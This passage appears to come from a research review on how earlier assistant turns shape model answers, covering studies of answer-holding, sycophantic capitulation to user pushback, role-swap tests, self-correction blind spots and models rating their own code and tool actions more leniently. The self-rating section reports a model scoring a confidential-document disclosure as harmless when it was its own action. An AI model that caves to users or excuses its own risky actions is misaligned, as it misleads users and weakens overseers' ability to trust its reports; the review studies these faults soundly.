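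Huang and colleagues applied their filler only to replies in which a language model acting as judge had already found material wrongly carried over from earlier turns. All 96 replies that they tested passed the same check after the replacement. This looks decisive, but the judge was looking for material from earlier replies, and the filler contained nothing relevant to carry over. Some of the 96 might also have passed if GPT-5.2 had simply written them again with the original history, and the test includes no such rerun. Their results on divided arithmetic problems are more informative about performance. There, accuracy partly recovered when they replaced the earlier replies with a short placeholder, and they did not limit the comparison to failures. (They also studied real conversations, where leaving out the assistant's side often made little difference.)

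### How gains and losses cancel out

In the replays by Li and colleagues, the small average effect is the net result of many changes in both directions. On the four tasks that graders mark simply as right or wrong, neutralisation turned 303 of 595 failures (51 percent) into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes (15 percent) into failures. The net gain was only 108 of 1,924 conversations, or 5.6 percent, because there were more than twice as many successes as failures before the edit.

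The redraw baseline shows how much of this could be chance. If a conversation succeeds with probability p on each run, the chance that it fails first and then succeeds is (1 − p)p, the same as the chance that it succeeds first and then fails. An edit with no effect would therefore produce about as many changes in each direction. With about 250 each way, 42 percent of failures would become successes and only 19 percent of successes would become failures, because there were fewer failures at the start. Random variation alone is unlikely to explain the excess of 108. The edit may have caused many more changes than that, but these counts aren't enough to determine how many.

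Neutralisation also measures effects other than consistency pressure. A score can rise because the model no longer repeats a wrong answer, or no longer copies a bad format or an irrelevant detail. To measure consistency pressure, the researchers would also have to check whether the original final answers agreed with the earlier answers more often than the replayed ones did.

Using recorded user messages also limits the measurement. The simulated user wrote each message in response to the original replies, and might have written something else after "Acknowledged". The measured effect therefore applies to a fixed set of user messages and leaves out any influence that earlier replies have by changing what the user writes.

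### Editing one reply at a time

To find out which replies matter, Li and colleagues also neutralised one earlier reply at a time and had the model rewrite all its later replies. They looked only at conversations in which the model did worse with the divided instruction than with the complete one. On tasks with a right or wrong result, this meant that the model succeeded with the complete instruction and failed with the divided one. On the other two tasks, captions and summaries, it meant that the model's score was at least 0.10 lower with the divided instruction. Of the 977 conversations that qualified, they used 237, with at most eight for each combination of model and task.

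In 151 of these conversations, or 63.7 percent, at least one edit improved the final score. With each conversation weighted equally, edits left the score unchanged at 57.6 percent of the positions, improved it at 31.5 percent and lowered it at 10.8 percent. The helpful positions followed no simple pattern, and the distance between an edited reply and the final request was almost unrelated to the result.

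The 63.7 percent applies only to conversations that had already gone badly. On tasks marked right or wrong, the starting score was always zero, so an edit could not make the result worse. All the harmful edits must therefore have come from the captions and summaries. A sample that included successful conversations would have shown more of the harm from removing replies.

Selecting failures also creates an apparent improvement by chance. Some of the conversations failed because of an unlucky run, and another run would probably have gone better even with the history unchanged. Conversations had about six edits on average. If each of six independent replays had a 16 percent chance of a better score for reasons unrelated to the edit, about 65 percent of conversations would improve at least once (1 − 0.84⁶ ≈ 0.65).

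The edits may still have had an effect despite that calculation. In the experiment, edits at 31.5 percent of positions led to an improvement, about twice the rate in this example. If those improvements had been spread evenly, about 90 percent of conversations would have had at least one, so they must have clustered in certain conversations. Those could be conversations in which several replies did harm, or ones so unstable that almost any edit could change the outcome.

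Li and colleagues tested whether some of the results were repeatable by running 60 edits with the largest effects two more times each at temperature zero. In 43 cases, the edit had the same effect in all three runs, whether it helped, hurt or made no difference. In the other 17, the effect varied. This shows that the results are fairly noisy, but it doesn't provide the missing baseline. For that, the researchers would have to rerun each original conversation unchanged, about as many times as they edited it, and count how often at least one run improved. The paper reports no such reruns.

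The average gain of 0.027 measures the effect of removing every earlier reply, including the useful ones, in both successful and failed conversations. The 63.7 percent figure is the share of failed conversations in which at least one of several edits helped. A mistaken reply can ruin a particular conversation even if the assistant's earlier replies do nearly as much good as harm across all conversations.

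## When models hold on to an answer and when they give it up

Li and colleagues changed only the assistant's messages, not the user's. In real conversations, the user may dispute an answer, and the model then either keeps it or changes it. Models have a reputation for both defending mistakes and dropping correct answers at the first objection. Pushback is a user message that disputes an answer or asserts a different one. Capitulation is giving up a correct answer under pushback without a good reason. It is a form of sycophancy, the tendency of models to favor agreeing with users over being truthful.

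### Showing and hiding the first answer

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, found both faults in the same models and measured them separately. They asked questions with two options, such as whether the latitude of Ban Pa Sak is 16.8 or 25.3 degrees, and recorded the model's answer and the probability it assigned to that answer. They then repeated the question in a second prompt, where the assistant turn contained either the model's answer or "xx" in its place. The "xx" removed the first answer completely, which no experimenter can do with a human participant.

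A user message then gave the model advice attributed to another language model, whose stated accuracy was between 50 and 100 percent. The researchers had invented this adviser, so they could make it agree, disagree or give no answer. The model then gave its final answer.

The main tests used Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, with 2,000 questions in each of 36 conditions. When the adviser gave no answer, Gemma never changed a visible answer but changed about 12 percent of hidden ones, judging from the published averages. When the adviser disagreed, Gemma changed 85 percent of its hidden answers but only 39 percent of its visible ones. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, showed a similar gap under disagreement, changing 82 percent of hidden answers and 36 percent of visible ones.

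A visible answer also raised Gemma's confidence in that answer by about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, although it added no information. Confidence here means the adjusted probability of the answer token. Asking a model how sure it is may measure something else. A later paper, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), argues that token probabilities track whether an answer is correct, while confidence stated in words mostly reflects how ready the model is to commit to it.

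To judge whether the models gave the advice too much weight, Kumaran and colleagues compared them with an ideal observer who follows Bayes' theorem. Let p be the initial confidence in an answer and a the adviser's accuracy. If the adviser picks the other option, confidence in the original answer should become

p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)a].

If an observer's initial confidence is 0.8 and an adviser who is right 70 percent of the time disagrees, the observer's confidence should fall to 0.24 / 0.38, or about 0.63, which is still high enough to keep the answer. In general, disagreement should change the answer only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than the observer's initial confidence.

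Gemma changed its answer much more readily. When its answer was hidden and the adviser was 70 percent accurate, it changed more often than not unless its initial confidence was above 0.96. At 60 percent accuracy, the threshold was 0.92. At 50 percent, the adviser is no better than a coin flip on a two-option question, so the threshold should be 0.5, but it was 0.77. Across all accuracies, disagreement lowered Gemma's confidence 2.6 times as much as it should have under the formula, while agreement raised it by roughly the right amount. The formula assumes that the stated accuracy is correct and that the adviser's mistakes are independent of the model's. Independence is doubtful because, according to the prompt, both had trained on the same data. The exact ratio is therefore less informative than the difference between the effects of disagreement and agreement.

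Seeing its own earlier answer makes the model too confident, and disagreement then reduces its confidence too much. In Gemma, the two errors largely cancelled when both were present, leaving it slightly overconfident on average. GPT-4o responded much more strongly to disagreement. When the adviser gave no answer, GPT-4o changed 35 percent of its hidden answers and 0.7 percent of its visible ones. When the adviser disagreed, it changed 88 percent of the hidden answers and 84 percent of the visible ones. Whether GPT-4o seems firm or easily led in a conversation could therefore depend on whether anyone objects.

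These figures come from the 2025 preprint. A revised version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026 under the title *Competing biases underlie overconfidence and underconfidence in LLMs*.

### Tests for copying and ownership

A model might keep a visible answer by simply copying it, without reconsidering the question. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues asked Gemma which of two numbers was even, a task it always got right, and replaced its answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed these wrong answers 75 percent of the time and its own correct answers 9 percent of the time, so it was not simply copying. But this task was very easy. Gemma's knowledge is weaker on the latitude questions, so it might rely more on copying there.

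Text in the prompt might also outweigh facts the model has to recall from training. The researchers therefore invented 400 cities and listed their latitudes in the prompt, so that it contained both the facts and the earlier answer. Gemma still changed its answer less often when the earlier answer was visible (17 percent) than when it was hidden (33 percent).

In another test, the user message told Gemma that the answer above came from a different language model of similar size. The effect of visibility disappeared, with Gemma changing 33 percent of the visible answers and 31 percent of the hidden ones, a difference that could easily be chance. This suggests that Gemma had held on to visible answers because they were its own, not just because they were in the context. However, the message also said that the other model's accuracy was unknown, and the original prompt gave no such warning about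 Gemma's own answer. The warning may explain some of the change. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) also supports the ownership explanation, reporting that six open models gave their own answers up to 26 percent more confidence than identical answers from a user.

### Asserted opinions and bare challenges

In Kumaran's study, the adviser either named an option or gave no answer. Users often object without proposing an alternative, and research on such objections goes back at least to the FlipFlop experiment of 2023. Philippe Laban and three co-authors challenged ten models on answers the models had just given. They used five challenges, none of which named another answer, and reported that performance dropped. The experiment had no version in which the models answered again without a challenge, so some of the changes could have come from asking twice.

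In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) tested eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in about 760,000 replays. Each replay contains a question, an answer in the assistant turn, one line of pushback and a request to answer again. As a control, they ran the same conversations without the pushback. They measured the effect of the pushback as the difference in the share of changed answers.

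Most of the questions describe an everyday action and ask whether it was morally wrong or acceptable. The researchers measure only whether the model changes its verdict and don't treat either verdict as correct. Some lines assert the opposite opinion, such as "I've thought about it and I'm fairly confident this was wrong." Others only challenge the answer, such as "I don't think your answer is right" or "Are you sure?"

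| Model | Effect of a fairly confident opinion (percentage points) | Effect of a mild challenge (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

The models' ranking under opinions was almost unrelated to their ranking under challenges. Huang and Zhang compared the rankings using rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Rankings under opinions of different strengths correlated with one another at 0.82, and rankings under polite challenges at 0.88, but the average correlation between an opinion ranking and a challenge ranking was −0.01. The same separation appeared in a repeat with 80 new questions and reworded lines.

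There were only two possible verdicts, so "I don't think your answer is right" implied the same verdict as an opposing opinion. If models responded only to what a message implied about the verdict, they should have ranked in a similar order under opinions and challenges. They did not, so they must also have been responding to the wording or to how confident the user sounded. The experiment does not separate those two.

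The correlation between opinions and challenges also depended on the answer format. In the main test, the models replied freely and ended with their verdict. When they had to reply "yes" or "no", the correlation rose to 0.65. Part of the rise occurred because pushback made the models say "no" more often, whichever verdict "no" stood for. When Huang and Zhang counted only questions on which changing the verdict required a "yes", the correlation was 0.34.

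### Firm and uncertain answers

Huang and Zhang had each model answer every moral question 21 times before applying any pressure. They treated an answer as firm if the model gave the same verdict all 21 times, and as near the model's boundary if at least four answers went the other way. Averaged over ten models, the fairly confident opinion had an effect about 40 points larger on answers near the boundary than on firm ones. Sonnet 5 had ten questions near its boundary, and the opinion changed its verdict on nearly all of them. Kumaran and colleagues likewise found that models changed their answers more often when their initial confidence was low.

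The line of opinion changed firm answers too. One question described someone pouring water on an open wound to remove bacteria. Sonnet 5 called this acceptable in all 21 runs and kept that verdict in the control, but switched to "wrong" after the single line of opinion. On average, the line changed Sonnet 5's firm answers 17.5 percentage points more often than the control did. The models gave firm answers to most of the questions, and the three models that opinions moved most did so on between 175 and 223 of the 240. In those three models, firm answers accounted for about half of the total effect, although the effect on each one was smaller than on other answers.

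A model's overall score therefore depends on the mix of questions. Suppose pushback has an effect of 10 points on firm answers and 50 points on uncertain ones. With 200 firm answers and 40 uncertain ones, the average effect is (200 × 10 + 40 × 50) / 240, or about 17 points. With 120 of each, it would be 30 points for the same model. The same question can also get a firm answer from one model and an uncertain answer from another, so a shared set of questions is not the same test for every model.

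The opposing opinion had little or no effect on two of the newest models. Claude Opus 5 showed no effect at any level of uncertainty, and GPT-6 Astra changed its first answer in only 2 of 24,000 replays. Astra was one of two models that ran with reasoning enabled, and its replays normally included the encrypted reasoning from its first answer.

### Explanations that anchor an answer

An assistant turn usually contains more than a verdict. Huang and Zhang tested whether an explanation makes a model less likely to give up the verdict. They planted a verdict alone, a verdict with a rationale the same model had written, or a verdict with a rationale twice as long. They planted each model's usual verdict in some replays and the opposite one in others.

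Without pushback, models were clearly less likely to return to their usual verdict when the planted verdict came with a rationale. When the planted verdict was one the model gave only occasionally, the redraw baseline for a return to its usual verdict was 79 percent. Models returned to it about 42 percent of the time with a bare verdict in view and about 31 percent of the time with a rationale. Doubling the rationale's length lowered the rate to 29 percent.

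Pushback removed most of this advantage. When the planted verdict was the model's usual one, a rationale reduced the effect of an opposing opinion by only 3 points on average. The reduction was more than 5 points for Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, while the effect increased slightly for Sonnet 4.6. Text of similar length containing only a claim of careful thought gave much of the same protection, so the argument's quality was not the main reason for it.

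An explanation can make a model look more sycophantic. For the less common verdicts, the share of answers that changed under pushback was nearly the same whether the planted text was long or short. Suppose it was 80 percent in both cases. Subtracting the share that changed without pushback would give a measured effect of 80 − 42 = 38 points with a bare verdict and 80 − 31 = 49 points with a rationale. The larger effect would come entirely from the model changing its answer less often without pushback when the verdict included a rationale.

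A worked calculation protected an answer from pushback better than a moral rationale did, at least in Sonnet 4.6. Huang and Zhang gave the model problems in which a short program updates two numbers over many rounds, and asked whether one of them ends above or below a threshold. Pushback raised the share of abandoned answers by 4 to 6 points when they had planted a complete and correct calculation, and by 17 to 32 points when they had planted only the final value and verdict. They also planted calculations in which an error in one round led to a wrong result. Sonnet 4.6 corrected these in 57 percent of replies to "I don't think your answer is right" and 38 percent of replies to "Are you sure?", but it gave up a bare wrong value more often after either line.

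In new versions of the program, the wrong calculations again made wrong answers less likely to be given up, but the benefit of correct calculations was too uncertain to confirm. Haiku 4.5 was less consistent. Compared with a bare value, a wrong calculation in the new versions made it more likely to give up the wrong answer when the user asserted the opposite, but less likely when the user only challenged the answer.

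### Recomputing and giving way

The arithmetic problems have correct answers, so a changed answer can be a correction or a capitulation. For each of the six models tested on them, Huang and Zhang measured how much pushback increased the rate at which the model changed wrong answers, and compared this with the increase for correct answers. They also checked whether the reply contained new work, defined as at least three written intermediate values.

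Sonnet 4.6 mostly corrected itself. The increase was larger for its wrong answers than for its correct ones, by 51 points under the fairly confident opinion and 65 points under the mild challenge. It showed new work in 15 percent of replies without pushback and in 70 to 91 percent under four of the six polite lines. Between 85 and 94 percent of the replies with new work ended on the correct side. The user's objection worked largely as a request to check the calculation, although Sonnet checked less when the user claimed to be certain.

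When Haiku 4.5 replied to the fairly confident opinion without showing new work, it changed its answer 98 percent of the time. The opinion raised the rate of changed answers by 16.5 points more when the original answer was correct than when it was wrong, so on balance it moved the model away from correct answers. "Are you sure?" tended to change more wrong answers than correct ones.

In one example, the correct number after 54 rounds is 87, which is below the threshold of 93.5. Haiku 4.5 first miscalculated it as 93, which still gave the correct verdict. After the user gave an opinion, it said it was recalculating and answered 94, just enough to reverse the verdict. It mentioned "cycle patterns" but didn't write out any rounds or show any other calculation that supported the new number.

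Both models ran with reasoning disabled, and Haiku 4.5 might do better with it enabled. A model may also have done a calculation internally without writing it in the visible reply.

### Harmful and beneficial revision

*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) counts harmful revisions (correct to wrong) separately from beneficial ones (wrong to correct). Four small open models answered 2,500 multiple-choice questions, then saw the answers of six simulated peers and answered again with their own first answer still in view. In the mixed condition, three peers gave the correct answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. In the other conditions, either all six gave the correct answer or all six gave the same wrong one.

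| Model | Harmful revision, mixed peers | Harmful revision, all peers wrong | Beneficial revision, mixed peers | Beneficial revision, all peers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1% | 95.5% | 55.6% | 98.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 51.7% | 61.3% | 24.4% | 39.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.5% | 18.4% | 3.2% | 5.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.8% | 79.6% | 44.0% | 59.0% |
| All four | 15.6% | 62.9% | 32.7% | 51.5% |

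Across the four models, harmful revision rose by 47 points when peers unanimously gave a wrong answer, while beneficial revision rose by only 19 points when they unanimously gave the correct one. Qu and colleagues conclude that models are much easier to mislead than to correct. They also point out that the questions a model first gets wrong are probably harder, which would make correction less likely even if the model treated all advice alike.

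The choice of baseline also contributes to the gap. With mixed peers, the correct answer already has three votes and no wrong answer has more than one. Switching to unanimously correct peers therefore adds three votes for the correct answer, while switching to unanimously wrong peers removes those three votes and gives one wrong answer all six. The models also differ. Qwen followed unanimous peers almost every time, whether they were right or wrong, and in Mistral beneficial revision rose more than harmful revision. The study provides good evidence that these models follow a unanimous group into error, but weaker evidence that unanimously correct peers inherently have less influence.

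Asking for step-by-step reasoning in both rounds reduced harmful revision from 64 to 37 percent when all peers were wrong, but it also made beneficial revision less common. Qu and colleagues suggest this may be because the reasoning for the first answer stays in the conversation and supports that answer whether it is right or wrong. Asking the models to reconsider after they had seen the peers' answers lowered harmful revision to 41 percent, but it also lowered beneficial revision from 53 to 33 percent when all peers were correct. The models mainly went back to their first answers.

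### Sycophancy as ordinary updating

A model should change its answer when the conversation supplies good evidence. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that factual sycophancy is largely this useful behaviour, except that the model gives too much weight to an unsupported claim. They took questions that four recent OpenAI and Anthropic models answered correctly and added a claim supporting a plausible wrong answer. The claim came from the user, a neutral third party or a seemingly credible source, such as an expert or a lookup tool.

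Credible sources changed the models' answers more often than users did, and had more influence when their stated accuracy was higher. When the user and a credible source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually followed the source. If models were changing their answers mainly to please the user, the user should have had more influence. Users still had more influence than neutral third parties, so the speaker's identity mattered somewhat.

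Shapira and colleagues also told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only an independent grader would. The user's false claim had about the same effect in both cases. But both prompts also said that only factual correctness would count, which may have reduced any attempt to please the user. A habit of agreeing learned in training could also persist when the user won't see the answer.

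Reducing sycophancy can therefore make a model less responsive to good evidence. In a comparison where half of the suggestions were correct and would have fixed a mistake, Opus 5 adopted 21 percent of those from users and only 27 percent of those from a credible source. Sonnet 5 adopted 78 percent and 98 percent. System prompts that warned against deferring to the user also lowered acceptance of suggestions from credible sources. In open models, Shapira and colleagues set to zero a small group of weights that supported sycophancy, which also weakened the models' response to corrections from reliable sources.

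### Why one flip rate is not enough

Many evaluations report a single flip rate, the share of answers that a model changes after pushback, which doesn't separate corrections from new errors. Suppose two models each answer 100 two-option questions, get 70 right, and change 30 answers when a user objects, so both have a flip rate of 30 percent. The first changes 24 of its 30 wrong answers and 6 of its 70 correct ones, and finishes with 88 right. The second changes 3 wrong answers and 27 correct ones, and finishes with 46 right.

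Researchers have to measure capitulation on answers that were initially correct and stubbornness on answers that were initially wrong. Both measurements need a control without pushback. A model that keeps a wrong answer after "Are you sure?" may not be stubborn, since the question gives it no evidence that the answer is wrong. Testing for stubbornness requires an objection backed by a good reason, such as a correct calculation or a reliable source.

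## Whether the assistant label matters

When Kumaran and colleagues attributed Gemma's answer to another model, they also warned that the other model's accuracy was unknown, so the change in attribution may not explain the result. Role-swap tests are meant to isolate the effect of attribution. Researchers have run several since 2025, and the results conflict.

### What a clean swap holds fixed

An experimenter could test whether the assistant label matters by putting "The canal opened in 1859" in an assistant message in one conversation and in a user message in another. A difference in the next reply can be attributed to the label only if the words, their position in the prompt, the request that follows them, and the format of the conversation are the same in both.

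The effect of the assistant label is hard to isolate because moving text from an assistant message to a user message changes other things too. Quoted text usually needs an introduction, such as "Another participant's worked solution", which the assistant's version lacks. The text normally comes after the question in an assistant message, but it might come before the question in a user message. A model has to reply to a user's claim, but it can leave a claim in its own message alone. Moving the text also changes the number of messages and the order of the speakers.

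Position alone can have a large effect. Ni (2026), in *Position Matters More Than Channel*, added a note with a wrong answer to multiple-choice prompts for Qwen3.5-27B, an open model. Without the note, the model missed about 1 percent of these questions. A bare note such as "The answer is B" raised the error rate to 22 percent when it came after the options, but only to 11 percent when it came at the end of the system message. When the note included a persuasive false argument, the error rate was higher with the note before the question (67 percent) than after the options (40 percent). Moving the note from the end of the system message to the start of the user message, which changes its role but barely changes its position, changed the error rate by only 3 to 6 points. The test didn't use the assistant's role, but it suggests that when a role swap also moves text past the question, the measured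 effect can come mostly from the change in position.

The result also depends on who the other speaker is. In Ni's prompts, a note from the session organiser or a professor caused about 10 points more errors than the same note from another participant, and about 25 points more when it came with a false argument. *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (Zhu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern with medical questions. When GPT-4o disagreed with a clinician, it switched to the clinician's answer 2 percent of the time if the clinician was a medical student and 13 percent if the clinician was a specialist. Moving a text out of the assistant's turn could therefore increase or decrease its influence, depending on the new speaker, so "someone else" is not a neutral baseline.

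Zhu and colleagues also describe a label-swap control, which changes an answer's position while keeping the competing opinions fixed. They use it to examine whether a model tends to keep its own answer because of how the interaction presents the two opinions. This kind of control can detect a preference for answers in a certain position. To detect a preference for the assistant's own text, an experimenter would have to keep the position fixed and change who the text is attributed to.

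### Errors in the model's unfinished reply

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested whether models correct an error in their own turn as readily as the same error in a user's message. In the simplest case, the user asks for the sum of 1 and 1. In one version, the assistant's reply begins with "The answer is 3." and the model continues it. In the other, the user's message includes that sentence after the question, and the model writes a new reply.

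The benchmark has three sets of errors. The first contains 286 trivial questions like the one above. For the second, GPT-4.1 inserted reasoning errors into the solutions of 1,313 school-level word problems. The third consists of 448 mathematical solutions with real mistakes by language models. A reply counts as correct if it reaches the right final answer despite the error. Tsui defines the self-correction blind spot as

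1 − P(correct | error in the assistant's turn) / P(correct | error in the user's message).

A value of 0 means that the model does equally well in both versions, and 1 means that it never recovers from an error in its own turn. If the model also never recovers from an error in the user's message, the formula would divide by zero, so Tsui sets the value to 0. The comparison with the user's message is meant to rule out ignorance, since a model that can correct the error there must have the necessary knowledge.

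Across 14 open models without a reasoning mode, the average blind spot was 64.5 percent. The blind spot is the relative drop in accuracy when an error is in the model's own turn instead of the user's message, not the share of errors missed. On the word problems, for example, Claude 3.5 Haiku reached the right answer 88.4 percent of the time when the error was in the user's message and 32.8 percent when it was in its own turn, a blind spot of 1 − 0.328/0.884, or about 0.63. On the real mistakes, the rates were 38.2 and 8.0 percent. The difference was smaller, 30 points instead of 56, but the blind spot was larger, at 0.79.

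Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 percent on average. With thinking turned off, Qwen3-32B reached the right answer in only 4.5 percent of cases when the error was in its own turn. Adding "Wait" raised this to 79 percent, compared with 89 percent in thinking mode. "But" and "However" also helped, though less.

Models can correct an error after "Wait" even though it remains in the assistant's turn, so the assistant label does not always prevent correction. But the word also makes it hard for the model to stop. In Tsui's example, the model ends its turn without adding anything to "The answer is 3.", whereas the user's version requires a reply. The swap therefore changes whether the message looks finished as well as its role. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot vary role and turn position separately, and limits the claim to conversational role rather than authorship.

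Reasoning models had a small blind spot or none, and a few did slightly better with errors in their own turn. Tsui attributes this to training on text that contains corrections.

### Errors the model made itself

In the main test, Tsui supplied the errors. The blind spot formula is uninformative for errors that a model made itself and left uncorrected. Collecting only such errors excludes every case in which the model corrected itself, so the success rate in the assistant's turn is zero by construction. The blind spot is then 1 − 0/x, where x is the share of errors the model catches in a user's message. This equals 1 whether x is 4 percent or 90 percent.

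For these errors, Tsui reports only the share that models caught when a user presented them. It was between 4.3 and 10.8 percent, far below what the 64.5 percent might suggest. Tsui treats this share as a lower bound on the errors a model could have caught, since the rest may include errors the model lacked the knowledge to catch and errors it missed despite having that knowledge.

Putting the error in a user turn also gives the model another chance to answer, so the change of role may not explain even the errors it catches. A fair control would leave the error in the assistant's turn and ask the model to check it again. If the model caught 5 percent of its errors in the control and 8 percent in the user's version, the change of role would account for only 3 percentage points.

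### Copying a claim into another role

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) inserted a false step, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's reasoning and let the model continue for two turns. They kept only the cases in which it left the error uncorrected. In every condition, they then told the model to audit its reasoning and explicitly correct anything wrong.

In the baseline, the false step appeared only in the model's own reasoning. In the other conditions, a copy of it also appeared in a user message, in the output of a calculator tool, or in a system message inside a block labelled "memory". The wording of the step and the final instruction were the same in every condition. The researchers tested nine models on arithmetic and logic problems in 12 combinations, with 30 problems in each. A reply counted as a correction only if it identified the false step and rejected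 it. The table shows the percentage of replies that were corrections in five of the combinations.

| Model and task | No copy | Copy from user | Copy from tool | Copy in memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, arithmetic | 17 | 43 | 43 | 70 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, arithmetic | 0 | 60 | 3 | 87 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, ordering puzzles | 0 | 93 | 27 | 77 |
| GPT-4o, arithmetic | 40 | 90 | 87 | 83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, arithmetic | 53 | 93 | 90 | 93 |

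At least one external role produced a statistically significant improvement in 10 of the 12 combinations, and the significant improvements ranged from 23 to 93 points. Nine of the 12 still showed a significant improvement after correction for the number of comparisons. Models that already identified most errors without a copy had less room to improve. In a smaller test, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 rejected the false step every time in all conditions.

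Chen and colleagues call this relabelling, but they leave the original claim in the model's reasoning and put a second copy in the external role. The copy might help just by repeating the claim right before the instruction. To test this, they put the second copy in the reasoning too. Qwen2.5-72B then corrected 23 percent of the arithmetic errors, compared with 17 percent without a copy and 70 percent with the copy in memory. Repetition therefore explains little of the improvement for this model and task, the only ones tested with this control.

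The word "memory" accounts for some of the remaining 47 points, and the role does not explain them all. When the block in the system message had the meaningless label "xqzy" instead, the correction rate was 30 percent, no better than the 33 percent from setting the claim apart with plain brackets and no role label. The label "retrieved" gave 63 percent and "note" gave 50 percent. For Qwen2.5-72B, much of the improvement seems to depend on what the label suggests about the source of the claim.

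The copies made the models more likely to report the error under the strict scoring, but had no clear effect on whether their final answers were right. In the baseline, the models seldom mentioned the false step but often worked around it, with Qwen2.5-72B giving the right final answer to 77 percent of the arithmetic problems and Llama-3.3-70B to 70 percent. With the copy in memory, the rates were 80 and 57 percent, and neither change was statistically significant. After the calculator's copy, Llama rejected the false step in only 3 percent of replies, but 87 percent of its final answers were right.

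Chen and colleagues suggest that the model can more easily single out and reject a claim when it appears in another role. General warnings about the reasoning did not have this effect. When told that earlier thoughts might contain errors, Qwen2.5-72B identified the false step in only 3 percent of cases. Reporting an error is useful when a person or another program needs to know about it, but the test cannot establish that wrong answers persist because the model treats them as its own.

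### Ratings of the model's own work

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate, but not revise, code changes and actions taken with software tools. The models usually rated correctness or risk on a scale from 0 to 10. In the baseline, the work appeared in a user message in a new conversation. In another version, it appeared in an assistant message, and the user then asked for a rating.

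Models tended to rate the same work as more correct or less risky when it appeared in an assistant turn. For example, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of disclosing confidential documents 9 or 10 in the baseline but 0 when the disclosure appeared as its own action.

Telling a model who wrote a piece of code had little effect on its risk ratings. Khullar and colleagues kept insecure code in the user's message and either told the model that it had written the code, told it that another model had, or didn't mention the author. Each model's average ratings typically differed by no more than half a point across these versions. Putting the code in an assistant turn lowered the ratings much more.

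The effect of the assistant turn was strongest when a model rated its own work, and often weak or absent when the work came from another model. For example, the researchers measured the chance that a randomly chosen code change that passed its tests would get a higher rating than a randomly chosen one that failed. When GPT-5 rated its own changes, this chance was 0.99 in the baseline and 0.92 when the code was in an earlier assistant turn. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's code, it stayed at 0.99 even with the code in an assistant turn. This suggests that the models weren't simply reading a follow-up request as a friendlier question, since that should have raised the ratings of any text placed in an assistant turn.

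In the coding tests, neither the assistant label nor the model's own writing was enough on its own to produce the full effect. GPT-5's code got normal ratings in a user message, and another model's code often got normal ratings in an assistant turn. But for some computer actions, the assistant turn lowered risk ratings even though the model had not generated the actions. A model may rate its own text more leniently because that text is more predictable to it, but the experiment does not test this. A lenient rating also doesn't show how the model would answer if it solved the problem again.

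### The same protection from a quoted answer

Ni's second experiment tests how a worked answer affects the model's response to later advice. Qwen3.5-27B first answered multiple-choice questions with a few sentences of reasoning. The prompt then presented this reasoning and answer either as the model's own previous turn or as another participant's worked solution. Another participant then asserted an answer in a note, and the model answered again. A control prompt was identical except that it had no note.

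The main results come from 100 questions, chosen so that the model's answers could plausibly change: it got each one right in three to five of seven preliminary trials. The table shows how often it gave up a correct answer after a wrong note, and how often it corrected a wrong answer after a correct note. The notes gave no reasons.

| What the prompt repeats | Correct answers lost, no note | Correct answers lost, wrong note | Wrong answers corrected, no note | Wrong answers corrected, correct note |
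|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.2% | 27.6% | 21.4% | 80.2% |
| Worked answer, own turn | 2.1% | 1.9% | 8.5% | 23.3% |
| Worked answer, quoted | 0.0% | 1.0% | 15.7% | 44.8% |

Ni measures protection as how much the repeated answer reduces the harm done by the wrong note. Without a repeated answer, the note raised the error rate by 27.6 − 5.2 = 22.4 points. With the answer in the model's own turn, the error rate changed by 1.9 − 2.1 = −0.2 points. The protection is the difference, about 22.6 points. Ni reports 22.3 because he counts only the questions with a readable answer in all four conditions. The published protection for the quoted answer is 22.2 points.

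If the model defended a correct answer because the answer was its own, quoting the answer should have protected it less. But both versions reduced the losses to 2 percent or less, which left little room for a difference. The test that attached a false argument to the wrong note is more informative. In that test, the model gave up 20.5 percent of its correct answers when they were in its own turn and 16.1 percent when they were quoted. The protection was again almost equal, at 16.3 and 15.8 points. Ni found no reliable difference, but the data don't rule out one of about five points.

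Meaningless text of similar length, such as "Let me think about this carefully", had no detectable protective effect, so the longer prompt probably does not explain the protection. In a separate check, Claude Sonnet 5.5 disputed 11 percent of the answer keys it examined. On the questions that passed, protection from a bare wrong note was smaller but still similar across the two conditions, at 14.6 points for the model's own turn and 15.4 for the quotation.

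The results for wrong first answers give more reason to think that ownership matters. Given a correct note, the model fixed 80 percent of these answers when the prompt did not repeat them, 45 percent when the prompt quoted them, and 23 percent when they appeared as the model's own turn. Part of the gap between the last two figures was not due to the note, because the model also corrected fewer answers without a note when they were in its own turn. After subtracting those corrections, the note's effect was about 15 percentage points for the model's own turn and 29 for the quotation.

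The gap is in the direction expected from a blind spot, but it may be due to chance. Ni compares each version with the condition without a repeated answer, but doesn't test the two versions against each other. The estimated reductions in successful corrections were 40 points for the model's own turn and 32 for the quotation, with heavily overlapping likely ranges of 15 to 64 and 10 to 53. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the two versions protect correct answers equally than that they make wrong answers equally hard to correct.

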